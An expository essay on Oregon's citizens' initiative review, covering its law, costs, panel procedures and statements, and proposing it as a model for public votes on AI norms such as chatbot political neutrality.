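# Citizens' initiative reviews as a model for public votes on AI norms

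## Public votes, small panels and the values of AI systems

In a citizens' initiative review, a small, randomly selected panel of voters studies a ballot measure for several days and then writes a short statement about it for other voters. Oregon made the practice law in 2011, and organisers have since tried it in other American states, Finland and Switzerland. People who want the public to have a say in how AI systems behave have recently become interested in similar panels. Most such panels report to a government or a company, whereas a general vote follows a review. This makes the review a natural model for anyone who wants large numbers of people to vote on the behaviour of AI but worries about how much they will know.

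### What voters know about ballot measures

An initiative is a proposed law or constitutional change that citizens put on the ballot by petition for voters to decide. In American states, a referendum commonly means a vote, also called by citizen petition, on whether to keep or repeal an existing law. Ballotpedia's *Laws governing the initiative process* counts 26 states that have one or both. The term "ballot measure" is broader and also covers measures that legislatures send to voters. New America's *A Case for (Responsibly) Expanding Citizen-Led Policymaking in the United States* notes that the United States has never held a national referendum, while Swiss citizens can propose constitutional amendments and force votes on new federal laws.

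Voters choosing between candidates can go by the party label. Party labels help less with ballot measures, because people's views on policy line up only loosely with the parties. The communication scholars Gastil, Reedy and Wells conclude in *When Good Voters Make Bad Policies* (2007) that voters on a measure have to educate themselves, and they present considerable evidence that many don't manage to.

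The wording of ballot measures is one obstacle. Many voters read only a measure's title, and the titles of the 164 statewide measures of 2026 required an average of 17 years of schooling, about the level of a first-year graduate student, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *2026 ballot measures are written at a graduate-school reading level, report finds* (2026). Colorado's titles averaged 33 years. The formulas behind these figures count syllables, words and sentences but do not measure the difficulty of the idea, so a title with a simple point can score as very hard to read if it is one long sentence. Still, the political scientists Shauna Reilly and Sean Richey, whose work Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure readability scores, 2026* (2026) summarises, scored 1,211 measures from 1997 to 2007 and found that voters skipped the harder ones more often.

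Some voters misunderstand a measure and vote against their own intentions, which is worse than skipping the question. In 2003 Washington State voted on Initiative 841, which would repeal new state rules on workplace ergonomics, so a "yes" was a vote against the rules. Just before the election, pollsters questioned several hundred registered voters in the state's largest county. Of those who had decided how to vote, about three in four were unsure whether the measure would overturn the rules or keep them. Roughly one in six of its supporters thought it would introduce ergonomics rules. About nine in ten voters on each side could give an argument for their own position, but fewer than half could recall one from the other side.

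Many voters also had the facts wrong. People who believed that only a handful of workers suffered ergonomics injuries each year, when the true number was in the tens of thousands, were more likely to vote for repeal. Gastil and colleagues report the same pattern for three Washington initiatives in 2006, where people with false beliefs tended to vote the way those beliefs favoured. They think this is because ideology filters which facts people take in and keep. If so, correcting a fact may change fewer votes than the correlation suggests.

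Voters also cannot count on campaigns to inform them. When consumer advocates in California put a drug-price measure on the ballot, the pharmaceutical industry backed a weaker rival measure and spent $80 million on the campaign. Both measures failed, which observers considered a win for the industry. Money is less decisive overall than such cases suggest, however. New America cites the economist John Matsusaka's analysis of more than 2,600 state initiatives, which found that only 4 percent of the successful ones benefited business, compared with 16 percent of the measures that legislatures referred to voters.

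Voters also lack time, since few can spend an evening reading about each question on a long ballot. In a survey of 700 Washington voters in October 2006, 11 percent said they were following the news about a renewable-energy initiative very closely, and about a quarter said the same of better-publicised measures on estate tax and property. Research from California links longer ballots to more abstention and more votes for the status quo.

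Voters may not need to know much about a measure to vote as better-informed people do. The political scientist Arthur Lupia studied a California election with five rival insurance measures on the ballot. He found that voters who knew little about the measures, but knew where the insurance industry stood, voted much like better-informed voters. They used the industry's position as an information proxy, a source people rely on when they lack the time to study a matter themselves. But a proxy is useful only to the extent that it fits the voter's own values, and Gastil and colleagues point to evidence that endorsements can systematically mislead even voters who think hard about their choice. The citizens' initiative review is best understood as an attempt to supply a better proxy, in the form of other voters who have no stake in the campaign and have studied the measure.

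### Minipublics and the review

The panel in a review is a minipublic, a small group that organisers choose by lot to resemble the population, and that learns about an issue and discusses it. Choosing by lot keeps out the people who would otherwise volunteer first, who tend to hold strong views. But a lottery alone can produce an unrepresentative panel when the group is small. If organisers draw 24 people at random from an electorate that is half women, the panel will have at least twice as many of one sex as of the other about 15 percent of the time. A community that makes up a tenth of the electorate will have no one on the panel about 8 percent of the time.

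Stratified random selection deals with this. Organisers still draw people by lot, but they keep the group's mix of traits such as age, residence and party close to the population's. According to the Oregon Legislature, Oregon balances its panels by age, race, gender, party, education and geography. The method guarantees balance only on the traits the organisers list. Busy or distrustful people can still decline the invitation, and the people who accept may differ from those who decline in ways that no list captures.

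In Oregon's version, 20 to 24 voters meet for three to five days to study a single measure. They question expert witnesses, work in small groups and test the campaigns' rival claims, then write a Citizens' Statement of a page or two for their fellow voters. The state prints it in the voters' pamphlet, the official booklet on candidates and measures that goes to every registered voter. Because Oregon votes by mail, the statement and the ballot reach people at about the same time, as the communication scholar John Gastil explains for the Scholars Strategy Network (2017). Some statements also include a panel tally, the count of panelists for and against the measure.

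### Who chooses how an AI system behaves

An AI norm is a rule or default for how an AI system should behave, such as when it should refuse a request. AI value-setting is the process of choosing those norms, and at present the companies that build the systems do most of it.

AI companies set out largely in writing how their systems should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a long document called the Model Spec, which separates rules that no user can override from defaults that users and business customers can change. Anyone at the company can propose an amendment, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company also takes comments from the public. It revises the document often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on August 18, 2026, that covered, among other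 things, how an assistant should handle a false premise in a question. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a comparable document for the Claude models, with a short list of absolute prohibitions and a much larger body of adjustable defaults.

OpenAI argues that smarter models will still need this drafting, because intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there are right answers, but cannot settle which trade-offs to make between values. That seems right, and it raises the question of whose trade-offs they should be.

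One small case is whether a chatbot should give its own opinion on contested political questions. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic has instructed Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to use neutral terms. One of the company's reasons is that a system that talks with a very large number of people could shift opinion across a society, while a friend arguing over dinner influences only a few people. Anthropic accordingly describes Claude's responses as "more like policies than individual choices". But it also treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. Reasonable people could weigh these two concerns differently, and engineers have no special authority to decide between them.

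Because of such cases, some researchers want the public involved. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that democratic processes can make power over AI more legitimate and spread it more equally, and may also lead to better decisions. It lists influential default behaviours among the controversial matters that these processes could help companies handle. Several developers have already run public input exercises, most of them advisory.

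### Asking everyone, or asking people who have studied the question

Suppose a developer wanted the public to settle the chatbot question. It could ask all its users and count the answers. This would collect raw preferences, meaning what people want or choose without special study or discussion. Everyone takes part and every answer counts equally, which is most of what people mean by a democratic decision. But few users would have thought about the difference between volunteering an opinion and giving one on request, what counts as "contested" (the existence of climate change? the right rate of income tax?), or the fact that businesses building on the model can switch some defaults off.

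The wording of the question would also strongly affect the result. In Houston in 1997, pollsters found 69 percent support for a measure banning the city's affirmative action policy, though only 28 percent opposed the policy itself. The measure was worded in terms of not discriminating or giving preference. The questions "Should AI systems be honest about their political views?" and "Should AI systems try to influence your politics?" could lead to the same norm but would probably get very different answers.

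The developer could instead convene a minipublic and ask for deliberated preferences, meaning what people want or choose after learning about the question and discussing it with others. Opinion researchers have long drawn a similar contrast. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes an ordinary poll as a snapshot of unreflective opinion. The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced, questions a representative sample before and after participants study and discuss an issue. It estimates what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider the issue.

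As Revel and Pénigaud observe, a small panel's considered judgement is hypothetical, and the actual public has not come to hold it. People who weren't on the panel may see no reason to accept its verdict. A small panel can also be unrepresentative by chance. If an electorate splits evenly on a measure, a random panel of 24 will still lean 16 to 8 or further in one direction about 15 percent of the time, before anyone has heard an argument. That is tolerable when the panel's task is to sort out facts and reasons, but it makes the panel a poor choice for deciding the measure itself.

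A citizens' initiative review combines the two methods by having a small panel deliberate and write a text for everyone to consult before voting. Gastil, writing on a London School of Economics blog, describes the aim as improving a larger electoral process by linking it to a small deliberative body. In the chatbot case, two dozen people would deliberate for several days. They might hear from engineers and from critics on the left and the right, and look at sample conversations under each rule. They would then write a page on what they had found, and all eligible voters would have that page when they voted. Voters could ignore it, and most would not have deliberated, so the vote would still measure raw preferences, though perhaps somewhat better informed ones.

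### What has to hold

How much luck that takes depends on a chain of five links, and losses along it multiply. If half the voters read a statement and a fifth of those readers learn something from it that bears on their choice, the panel's days of work have reached one voter in ten. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

1. A fair panel. The panelists have to resemble the electorate closely enough that other voters can see people like themselves among them, and the organisers must not tilt the discussion through their choice of witnesses or materials.
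2. A sound statement. What the panel writes has to be accurate, clear to someone who was not there, and relevant to the decision. A careful discussion can still end in a muddled page.
3. Readers. Readership, the share of voters who say they read the statement, depends on delivery as much as on quality. Oregon has an official booklet that goes to every registered voter. A vote among the users of a chatbot would need some equivalent.
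4. Learning. Readers have to come away knowing more, including facts that do not suit their side. If ideology filters facts as strongly as Gastil and colleagues suspect, this is where a well-made statement could fail.
5. A vote that counts. When Oregonians approve an initiative, it becomes law. A vote on an AI norm has no such standing unless a developer or a government grants it. Ovadya and colleagues set out a scale of possibilities. At the weak end a company takes the public's output as advice and interprets it as it likes. Further up, the decision takes effect unless the company vetoes it on grounds fixed in advance, and beyond that the company has no veto at all. They also warn against moving up the scale while participants are poorly informed, since the company could then bind itself to a bad decision. The opposite risk is that people who expect a developer to set their vote aside will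 have little reason to read a statement before casting it.

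## How Oregon's review is set up, run and paid for

The review is part of Oregon law, but the state has never paid for a panel, and the last statewide one met in 2016. Most of what researchers know about what happens inside a panel still comes from Oregon's early rounds.

### From citizens' juries to a state law

The review grew out of the citizens' jury, which Ned Crosby and Patricia Benn developed in the 1970s at the Jefferson Center, a nonprofit in Minnesota. They brought together 24 randomly selected people to deliberate on a public question, according to Daniel Schugurensky's interview with Elliot Shuford, who helped bring the review to Oregon. In a 2000 book, Gastil proposed adapting the method to ballot initiatives.

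Crosby tried Washington State first. According to Philanthropy Northwest's *Bright Spot in Oregon*, he and Benn toured the state in 2004 to promote the idea and then lobbied its legislators, but the resulting bill stalled in committee in 2007. They turned to Oregon, where they began working with Shuford and Tyrone Reitman, both recently out of policy school. The four set up Healthy Democracy Oregon, a nonprofit that Crosby and Benn funded, and ran an unofficial trial in 2008.

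The trial helped persuade Oregon's legislators to authorise a pilot in 2009. House Bill 2895 let the secretary of state appoint an organisation to run panels on up to three initiatives. Healthy Democracy Oregon got the job and held two panels in Salem in August 2010. The pilot law expired in January 2011, and later that year the legislature made the review permanent through House Bill 2634, which passed the House by 36 votes to 22 and the Senate by 22 to 8, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*.

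### What the law requires

Sections 250.137 to 250.149 of the Oregon Revised Statutes, in the chapter *Initiative and Referendum* (Oregon Legislature, 2023), now put an 11-member Citizens' Initiative Review Commission in charge. Participants in the latest round of reviews choose six former panelists and two former moderators as members. The governor appoints the other three from people who have served as the fifth member of a committee that writes a measure's official explanation for the voters' pamphlet. The committee's other four members, two supporters and two opponents of the measure, choose the fifth. Senate party leaders recommend the governor's three appointees. If only two parties sit in the Senate, the party that isn't the governor's recommends two of them.

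This way of staffing an agency is unusual. It limits the role of party politicians and gives most of the seats to people who have taken part in a review and probably liked it.

The commission selects one or more initiatives that will appear on a general-election ballot. It must consider each measure's fiscal impact, whether the measure would amend the state constitution and whether there is money for a review. It may also add its own criteria. It cannot select measures that the legislature refers to voters or referendums on laws already passed.

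Each initiative gets its own panel of 18 to 24 voters. The commission must use survey sampling methods that give every voter a similar chance of selection, as far as practicable, and must match the panel to the electorate on four traits in a fixed order of priority:

1. where people live
2. party affiliation
3. voting history
4. age

The order matters when few people accept the invitation, because organisers who cannot match every trait must match geography and party first. Voting history is on the list so that the panel does not consist entirely of people who vote every time. The commission may also consider gender, ethnicity and anything else it thinks relevant. Education is not among the four required traits, although Healthy Democracy Oregon matched for it in 2010 and 2012. Its omission seems a weakness in the law, since people with more schooling are probably more willing to volunteer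 for several days of policy study.

Panelists receive travel expenses, as well as daily pay at a rate the commission sets. They meet for three to five consecutive days and at least 24 hours in total, unless the commission's rules provide otherwise. They hold public hearings, where supporters and opponents of the measure get equal time unless a majority of panelists decide otherwise.

The initiative's chief petitioners (its official sponsors) name two people to argue for it. If they don't do this in time, the commission may name two supporters, so a campaign cannot block a review by staying away. The commission always names the two opponents, because an initiative has no official opposition. This gives the commission influence over how good the case against a measure will be.

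Two paid moderators run the sessions. They need experience in mediation and must complete the commission's training course. If anyone complains about a panel, the commission must pass the complaint to the panelists by their third day. After the election, moderators and two members of each panel write separate reports on how the procedure worked. The law does not provide for an outside evaluation.

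### A week on the panel

The 2010 pilot panels met under the earlier law, which required five days. *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature* (Gastil and Knobloch, 2010) gives their timetable almost minute by minute. One panel studied Measure 73, which set longer minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and jail terms for repeat drunk drivers. The other studied Measure 74, which would have licensed nonprofit shops to supply medical marijuana.

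Healthy Democracy Oregon mailed invitations to 10,000 voters, and 3.5 percent replied. From that pool of about 350 people, its staff picked 24 panelists and five alternates for each week, without knowing their names. Panelists received $150 a day plus travel, lodging and in some cases childcare. The panels closely matched the electorate. The sentencing panel, for example, had one more Democrat and one fewer independent than planned. But because so few of the people invited replied, panelists could still have differed from the electorate in many ways that matching cannot catch.

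Panelists spent Monday on orientation. They learned the ground rules, practiced picking out claims and forming questions, and read the public documents on the measure, including its title, summary and draft financial estimate. In the afternoon they heard short written positions from each side and noted their first questions. Moderators urged them to stay in "learning mode" and put off taking a position.

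The advocates appeared on Tuesday. Supporters had an hour, and opponents had ten minutes to rebut them. Opponents then had their own hour, and supporters had ten minutes to reply. After lunch the panelists broke into small groups to list the main claims and the questions still open, and each side came back for half an hour to respond. The week's timetable gave each side two hours and twenty minutes in total.

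Before going home on Tuesday, the panelists chose witnesses for the next morning. Staff had drawn up a list of experts with suggestions from both sides, and the panelists voted by computer, based on what they still needed to know. This keeps staff and advocates from controlling the choice, though they do control the list. Because witnesses learned only the evening before that the panel wanted them, many could not come in person and some could not take part at all.

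The panelists heard witnesses on Wednesday morning. In the afternoon they made a first attempt at the key findings, the part of the Citizens' Statement meant to give voters reliable facts, and discussed the best reasons on each side. On Thursday they heard more witnesses and the advocates' closing arguments, voted on the key findings, and then discussed for the first time which way they were leaning.

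On Friday the panel divided into supporters and opponents, and each group wrote its argument for the pamphlet. The groups then exchanged drafts, commented on them and made final changes before a press conference at five o'clock. The timetable left too little time for writing, and in both weeks some panelists formed committees and worked on drafts after hours.

Supporters of longer prison sentences told the panel, without giving a source, that every dollar spent on prison saved the state four dollars. The panelists later saw a chart that put the saving at $1.03. On Friday the three panelists who still backed the measure discussed using the four-dollar figure in their argument. It would have been their best number, but they decided against it because they had no way to prove it.

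The organisers kept the same five-day plan in 2012 and later shortened it. The statements collected by the Citizens' Initiative Review (2021) show that Oregon's 2014 panels had 20 members each and met for three and a half days. One panel finished with 19 after a member resigned for medical reasons.

### How well the panels deliberated

Gastil and Knobloch judged the 2010 panels against a definition of good deliberation that drew on Gastil's earlier work. Under this definition, a panel should analyse the issue rigorously, discuss it democratically and produce a well-reasoned statement. Three researchers sat in on the sessions and compared each agenda item with its purpose. The team later read transcripts, and a research assistant checked the claims in the statements against the evidence the panel had heard. The researchers then graded ten aspects of each week from A to F.

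In *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2012. That year one panel studied Measure 85, which would direct certain corporate tax refunds to schools, and another studied Measure 82, which would allow private casinos.

| What the researchers graded | Sentencing, 2010 | Marijuana, 2010 | School funding, 2012 | Casinos, 2012 |
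|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning basic information | B+ | B+ | B+ | A- |
| Examining underlying values | B- | B | B | A |
| Considering alternatives | A | B | A | B |
| Weighing pros and cons | A | A | A | A- |
| Equal opportunity to participate | A | A | A | B+ |
| Understanding the information | B+ | B+ | A- | B+ |
| Considering different views | A | A | A | A- |
| Mutual respect | A- | A | A | B |
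| Informed decision making | A- | A | A | B |
| Freedom from pressure | A | A | A | A- |

Knobloch and colleagues wrote that scores in 2012 were higher in many areas. The discussion of values, which was weak in 2010, did improve. But the overall average was almost the same as in the 2010 report, and the 2012 casino panel scored lower than the 2010 marijuana panel on six of the ten criteria.

Grades for values were low in 2010 because panelists had to name the central issues on the first day, when they knew almost nothing about the measure, and could not revise the list later. One member of the sentencing panel complained on Wednesday that a few of the original ideas no longer seemed important. This might be a small flaw for an ordinary tax measure, but it is more serious where the main disagreement is about values.

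The panelists also rated the process in questionnaires at the end of each day and each week. All 48 members of the 2010 panels believed by Friday that they had learned enough to make an informed decision. Two months later, 38 of them answered a follow-up; two said they had not learned enough after all, and one was unsure. Satisfaction was high throughout, and highest on the marijuana panel, where 23 of the 24 members chose the top rating at the end of the week.

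Most panelists in 2010 said they had arrived undecided. The sentencing panel finished 21 to 3 against its measure, and the marijuana panel 13 to 11 in favour. Nineteen of the 24 marijuana panelists said they had made up their minds on Thursday or Friday, after hearing nearly all the evidence. This is consistent with panelists listening before they decided, though it relies on their memory. The researchers did not ask for opinions at the start of the week because they feared this would influence the discussion.

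On the Tuesday of the sentencing week, eight of 24 panelists said they had trouble following the discussion at least occasionally. Two complained the next day about a member who tried to control the proceedings, and a few felt the moderators treated them like children. Several resented the measure's lead supporter, who told them the subject was too complex for people without training and closed with a slide show of car-crash victims.

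The 2012 questionnaires also give reason to question the grades. On the Thursday of the school-funding week, when drafting began, nine of 24 panelists said they had felt pressure at least occasionally to agree with something they were unsure about. That panel got an A for freedom from pressure. The casino panel's highest count was lower, at five of 24 on the Friday, but it got an A-.

The researchers who graded the review had ties to it. Gastil was among the first to propose a process like it, as his own report discloses. In 2010 the research team and the organisers' staff helped check the panelists' draft arguments for errors, so the researchers graded statements they had helped to correct. In 2012 Crosby, Reitman, Shuford and other people working for Healthy Democracy Oregon commented on the study's design and analysis. None of this was secret. The money for the research came from elsewhere,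 chiefly the National Science Foundation in 2010 and the Kettering Foundation in 2012, and the 2010 report made 27 recommendations for improvement. But no unconnected team graded the same sessions, and the researchers did not compare the panels with a cheaper or shorter alternative. The panelists' raw answers deserve more weight than the letter grades. They suggest that most of these volunteers understood the discussion, had a chance to speak and thought the staff were fair.

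The most persistent difficulty was that an initiative's opponents could be less prepared than its sponsors, which giving both sides equal time did little to fix. Panels meet in August, when sponsors have long been organised because they had to write the measure and gather signatures, but opponents may not have a campaign yet. In 2010 the review's organisers passed over another initiative partly because it had no organised opposition. The opponents of the marijuana measure, a sheriff and a district attorney, worked more than two hours away and could not attend the whole week. They also offered the panel fewer alternatives to the measure than the opponents of longer sentences had.

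### What a review costs and who pays

A week-long panel cost about $125,000 in 2010, according to figures from Reitman in BlueOregon's *More About Citizens' Initiative Review*. About $18,000 of that was panelists' daily pay, and the rest covered expenses such as lodging, meals and rooms at a conference centre.

When the legislature was considering the permanent law, Healthy Democracy Oregon estimated that four panels over two years would cost $622,500, including a full-time director, or about $156,000 a panel. In *Fiscal Impact of Proposed Legislation*, the state analyst Kim To (2011) noted that the organisation had raised about $500,000 for the 2008 trial and the 2010 pilot and had promised to fund the first two years. Nobody had identified a lasting source of money for later years.

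Costs later came down, probably in part because the panels had become shorter and smaller. *Financial Considerations*, a funding request to the legislature for the 2020 election, estimated that a single review would cost $75,000 to $80,000 and the commission's staff another $25,000 to $35,000 a year. Holding one review every two years would therefore cost $125,000 to $150,000 over the two years, including staff. By comparison, drug companies spent $80 million on one California campaign.

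But the commission can raise this money only from some donors. The law bars gifts from political committees, corporate and union treasuries, and anyone who might pass their money along. The commission must also publish the name of anyone who gives more than $100 in a year. These are sensible protections for a body that has to look neutral, but they exclude most of the organisations that regularly spend money on ballot measures, leaving foundations and individual donors. The Democracy Fund, a foundation, has supported a review in Oregon and efforts to spread the practice to other states.

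In 2011 the legislature gave the new commission permission to spend one dollar, as a placeholder, and the commission had to ask for more in September 2012, a month after that year's panels had met. It had no permanent staff and borrowed staff from the state's health licensing agency. The Oregon Legislative Fiscal Office's *2013-15 Budget Review* (2013) called this start "eventful and problematic" and recommended abolishing the commission as a separate agency, on the grounds that supporters of the review would probably carry on the work anyway. The legislature kept the commission and made it a semi-independent agency.

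Section 250.149 requires the commission to determine, four months before each general election, whether its account can cover its duties, the panels and the printing of their statements. If the account cannot, the commission may not hold reviews or submit statements for that election, so its duty to review at least one initiative applies only when donors have given enough money.

### Where the review stands now

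Statewide panels met in 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016. None met in 2018 or 2020, for lack of funds, according to the Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office's *Direct Democracy in Oregon* (2020). The request to the legislature for 2020 was for an endowment and some public money to attract other donors. No panels appear to have met in 2022 or 2024 either, although Oregonians voted on initiatives in both years.

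The Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 2125* (2023) would have abolished the commission by repealing all the sections on the review. Its sponsor, Representative Kevin Mannix, had been a chief petitioner of Measure 73, the sentencing initiative that the 2010 panel opposed by 21 to 3. That vote may have had nothing to do with the bill, since it would also have rewritten much of the initiative process, including the rules on paid signature gatherers and on financial estimates. The bill did not become law, and Counsel Stack's *Determination of sufficient funds for commission and citizen panels* (2026) still lists the funding section as part of Oregon's statutes.

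The long gap also undermines the commission. Participants in recent reviews are supposed to choose eight of its 11 members, who serve four-year terms. After an election without a panel, there are no new participants to choose members, and the governor can fill a vacancy only for the rest of an unexpired term.

Oregon also has fewer initiatives to review than it once did. Its voters faced an average of ten at each general election in the 1990s and 2000s, the commentator Tim Nesbitt (2026) pointed out in *Are we letting Oregon's initiative process become a playground for political weirdness?* The average fell below four in the 2010s and has since dropped to about two. In November 2026 there were none, for the first time since 1966. Petitioners had filed 88 proposals, but only a ban on hunting, fishing and most ranching and farming practices came close to qualifying.

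The legislature referred no measures to the 2026 ballot (Maldonado, 2026, *Nearly every proposed Oregon initiative won't make it onto the November ballot*), and the commission could not have reviewed any if it had. In May, Oregonians voted on parts of a law that raised the gas tax. The commission had no power to review that measure, both because it was a referendum and because the vote was not held at a general election.

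The next chance for a regular review is therefore November 2028. Several groups that fell short in 2026 plan to try again then, including a bipartisan campaign to open the state's primaries to all voters. The commission must decide by early July 2028 whether it can afford a panel. Petitioners' signatures are due at the same time, so donors may have to commit money before anyone knows whether there will be an initiative to study.

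## What the panel writes for voters

After several days of study, a panel has about one page to tell other voters what it learned. Section 250.141 of the Oregon Revised Statutes, *Citizen panel statements*, sets out what that page may contain. The organisers mostly decide how the panel turns testimony into text, and they have changed the method more than once.

### The parts of the statement

The panel can file up to four texts of no more than 250 words each:

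- key findings, which summarise impartially what the panel found and may include the number of panelists who agree
- a case for the measure
- a case against the measure
- additional policy considerations about the measure's subject or cost, which need the support of at least three-quarters of the panelists

If the panel is unanimous, it files the sentence "No panelist took this position" for the other side. The law sets no minimum vote for a key finding and does not require a panel tally on the measure as a whole.

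The campaigns' representatives see the drafts before the panel files them. Each side can comment on the key findings and on the case for its own position, and the panel can revise its text or ignore the comments. The secretary of state then adds a short description of the review and a disclaimer that the opinions belong to the panelists, that the state does not endorse them, and that the panel cannot judge whether a measure is legal. Under the draft pamphlet manual in the Oregon Secretary of State's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025), the statement must fit on one page.

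The same pamphlet carries an official explanatory statement of up to 500 words. A five-member committee that includes supporters and opponents of the measure writes it, and at least three members must approve it. The Oregon Revised Statutes' *Preparation and filing of explanatory statement of measure* (2019) requires this text to be "impartial, simple and understandable". The state holds a public hearing on it, and anyone still dissatisfied can ask the Oregon Supreme Court for a different version. In an opinion published by FindLaw, the court accepted two objections to the explanatory statement for Measure 59, a proposed ban on using public resources to collect political funds, and changed the text. Section 250.141 provides no such appeal against a panel's statement, so the panel has to catch its own mistakes.

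### From claims to sentences

In 2010 and 2012 the panelists wrote the key findings themselves. Twenty-four people find it hard to edit a text together, and Gastil, Knobloch and Richards (2015) report in *Empowering Voters through Better Information* that the drafting day was often the most difficult of the week. Panelists responded by forming small groups to write drafts, which was quicker but gave a few people more influence than the rest.

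Healthy Democracy changed the method in 2014. Panelists now began with a list of claims that the campaigns had written:

1. They paired claims that conflicted and turned the disagreements into questions.
2. Advocates from both sides answered the questions together, in sessions on why the measure was on the ballot, what it contained and what effects it might have. They could challenge each other directly, which the earlier format had not allowed.
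3. Panelists edited the claims and sorted them by strength and reliability. They could also add their own, though they had little time to do so.
4. They voted to narrow the list to about ten claims, which became the key findings.
5. Organisers assigned panelists at random to write the case for or against the measure, and the two groups commented on each other's drafts when time allowed.

This saved hours of arguing over grammar, but it let the campaigns write the first draft. Panelists often voted on claims before editing them, so they could lose an important point because of one wrong figure or loaded phrase. They also had less help checking the campaigns' claims, because Healthy Democracy had largely stopped using the neutral background witnesses who tested them in earlier years.

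Panels sometimes kept the campaigns' wording in their statements. In August 2014 an Oregon panel studied a measure on labels for genetically engineered food, and two weeks later a Colorado panel studied a similar one. Both panels told voters that the labels "would NOT tell consumers" which ingredients were genetically modified. The sentence is identical in the two statements, including the capitals, except for the name of the measure. Some of the same advocates appeared before both panels.

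### Measure 92: labels on genetically engineered food

The panel of 20 opposed the Oregon measure, Measure 92, by 11 to 9. Voters then rejected it by 837 votes out of 1.5 million, according to the recount figures in Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 92, Mandatory Labeling of GMOs Initiative (2014)*.

The panel's ten key findings take up about 250 words in the collection published by the Citizens' Initiative Review. In the measure's favour, the panel found that labels would give shoppers more information and control, and that food prices had not gone up in the 64 countries that already required them. Against it, the panel found that shoppers could already buy organic or "non-GMO" food, and that meat from animals raised on genetically engineered feed would not need a label. It also found that printing labels would cost little compared with keeping engineered and ordinary crops apart all the way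 to the shop.

In its case for the measure, the panel also wrote that labels were neither a warning nor a ban, that they might help farmers who grow traditional crops, and that questions remained about long-term health effects. Its case against focused on the labels' reliability. The panel wrote that thousands of products would need the label "even if they're not" genetically engineered, while thousands of others with engineered ingredients would not. The measure's text required labels only on food produced at least partly with genetic engineering, and the panel did not explain how other food would come to need one.

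The statement reads as if it was assembled from separate pieces. The figure of 64 countries appears twice in the key findings and again in the case for the measure. Three of the five points against the measure repeat key findings almost word for word. One of them is that labelling itself is "a tiny fraction" of the cost of compliance. The case against leaves out the next sentence from the key findings, which explains where the larger costs arise, so a reader could easily take the point as an argument for labels. Another key finding begins "Importantly, these costs", but it follows a finding about salmon, and the costs it refers to appear four findings earlier.

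The oddest finding is about salmon. It mentions fish with genes from "an eel-like organism" and concludes that "we should label them". This is an argument for the measure, yet the panel included it as a finding even though most panelists opposed the measure. The most likely explanation is confusion about the voting. Gastil and colleagues report that the panelists and moderators were sometimes unsure whether a vote was to shortlist a finding or to publish it, and that the panel had to stay late to finish. Only three of the 20 panelists were very satisfied with their key findings. In Phoenix a month later, after the organisers had fixed the procedure, 13 of the 20 panelists were very satisfied with theirs.

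The panel's statement works as a supplement to the official description of a measure but would be a poor replacement for it. The ballot title includes a summary, which must be concise, impartial and no longer than 125 words. For Measure 92, the summary covered who had to label what, how the measure defined genetic engineering, which foods were exempt, and the right of the state and of injured citizens to sue. It did not discuss costs, other countries or how useful the labels would be. The panel covered all of those but left out the definition, the starting date and the lawsuits. A voter who read only the panel's page would not have known that citizens could take food companies to court.

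### Measure 74: a panel split 13 to 11

The 2010 panel on medical marijuana was just as closely divided. Its members wrote the case for the side they supported, and the tone was closer to a campaign's. Supporters promised a "safe, compassionate and prompt" program, while opponents called the measure "a thinly veiled attempt to legalize marijuana".

Researchers who watched the 2014 panels thought that random assignment made the writers care less about winning and more about what voters needed to know. It also gave a small minority a fair share of the good writers. But the published case against Measure 92 still began "We, 11 members", as if the 11 opponents had written it.

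More usefully, the marijuana panel published the number of panelists who agreed with each key finding. Twenty-three of the 24 agreed that the measure was unclear about regulation and enforcement, so at least 12 of its 13 supporters accepted a serious criticism of it. Twenty-two, including at least nine of the 11 opponents, agreed that the program would pay for itself. Voters can see from these counts which points both sides largely accepted. Oregon's other panels in 2010 and 2012 also published them, but the 2014 statements did not include them.

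### What a panel tally can and cannot show

In 2010 the panel's tally appeared in capitals above each side's case. In 2012 the headings on the two cases, "Majority Statement" and "Minority Statement", made it more prominent. In 2014 Oregon's statewide panels moved the number into the opening words of each case and identified the majority and minority in a line below.

In 2014, a panel in Jackson County, Oregon, studied a ban on genetically engineered crops, and another in Phoenix studied a pension reform. Both panels took a vote but left it out of their statements. Gastil and colleagues explain that the omission was partly the preference of local partners such as the Morrison Institute, the Arizona State University centre that helped run the Phoenix review.

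A good statistical reason to leave out the tally is that 24 people are too few to estimate public support precisely. For a random sample of that size, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 24), or about 20 percentage points. The marijuana panel voted 13 to 11 in favour, or 54 percent, which is compatible with public support anywhere between about 34 and 74 percent.

Suppose that 55 percent of voters favour a measure, a comfortable win in most elections. The chance that exactly *k* members of a random panel of 24 favour it is C(24, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(24 − *k*), where C(24, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 24. The panel would split evenly about 14 percent of the time and have a majority against the measure about 24 percent of the time. Nearly two panels in five would therefore fail to show the majority in favour. Balancing the panel by party and age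 helps a little when those traits predict opinion, but 24 people are still too few for a reliable poll.

The first nine reviews show how the tallies compared with the results:

| Measure | Panel | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing, 2010 | 21–3 against | 57% for |
| Medical marijuana, 2010 | 13–11 for | 56% against |
| School funding, 2012 | 19–5 for | 60% for |
| Casinos, 2012 | 17–7 against | 71% against |
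| Engineered crops, Jackson County, 2014 | 14–6 for (unpublished) | 66% for |
| Open primaries, 2014 | 14–5 against | 68% against |
| Food labels, Oregon, 2014 | 11–9 against | 50.03% against |
| Food labels, Colorado, 2014 | 11–9 for | 66% against |
| Pensions, Phoenix, 2014 | 11–8 against (unpublished) | 57% against |

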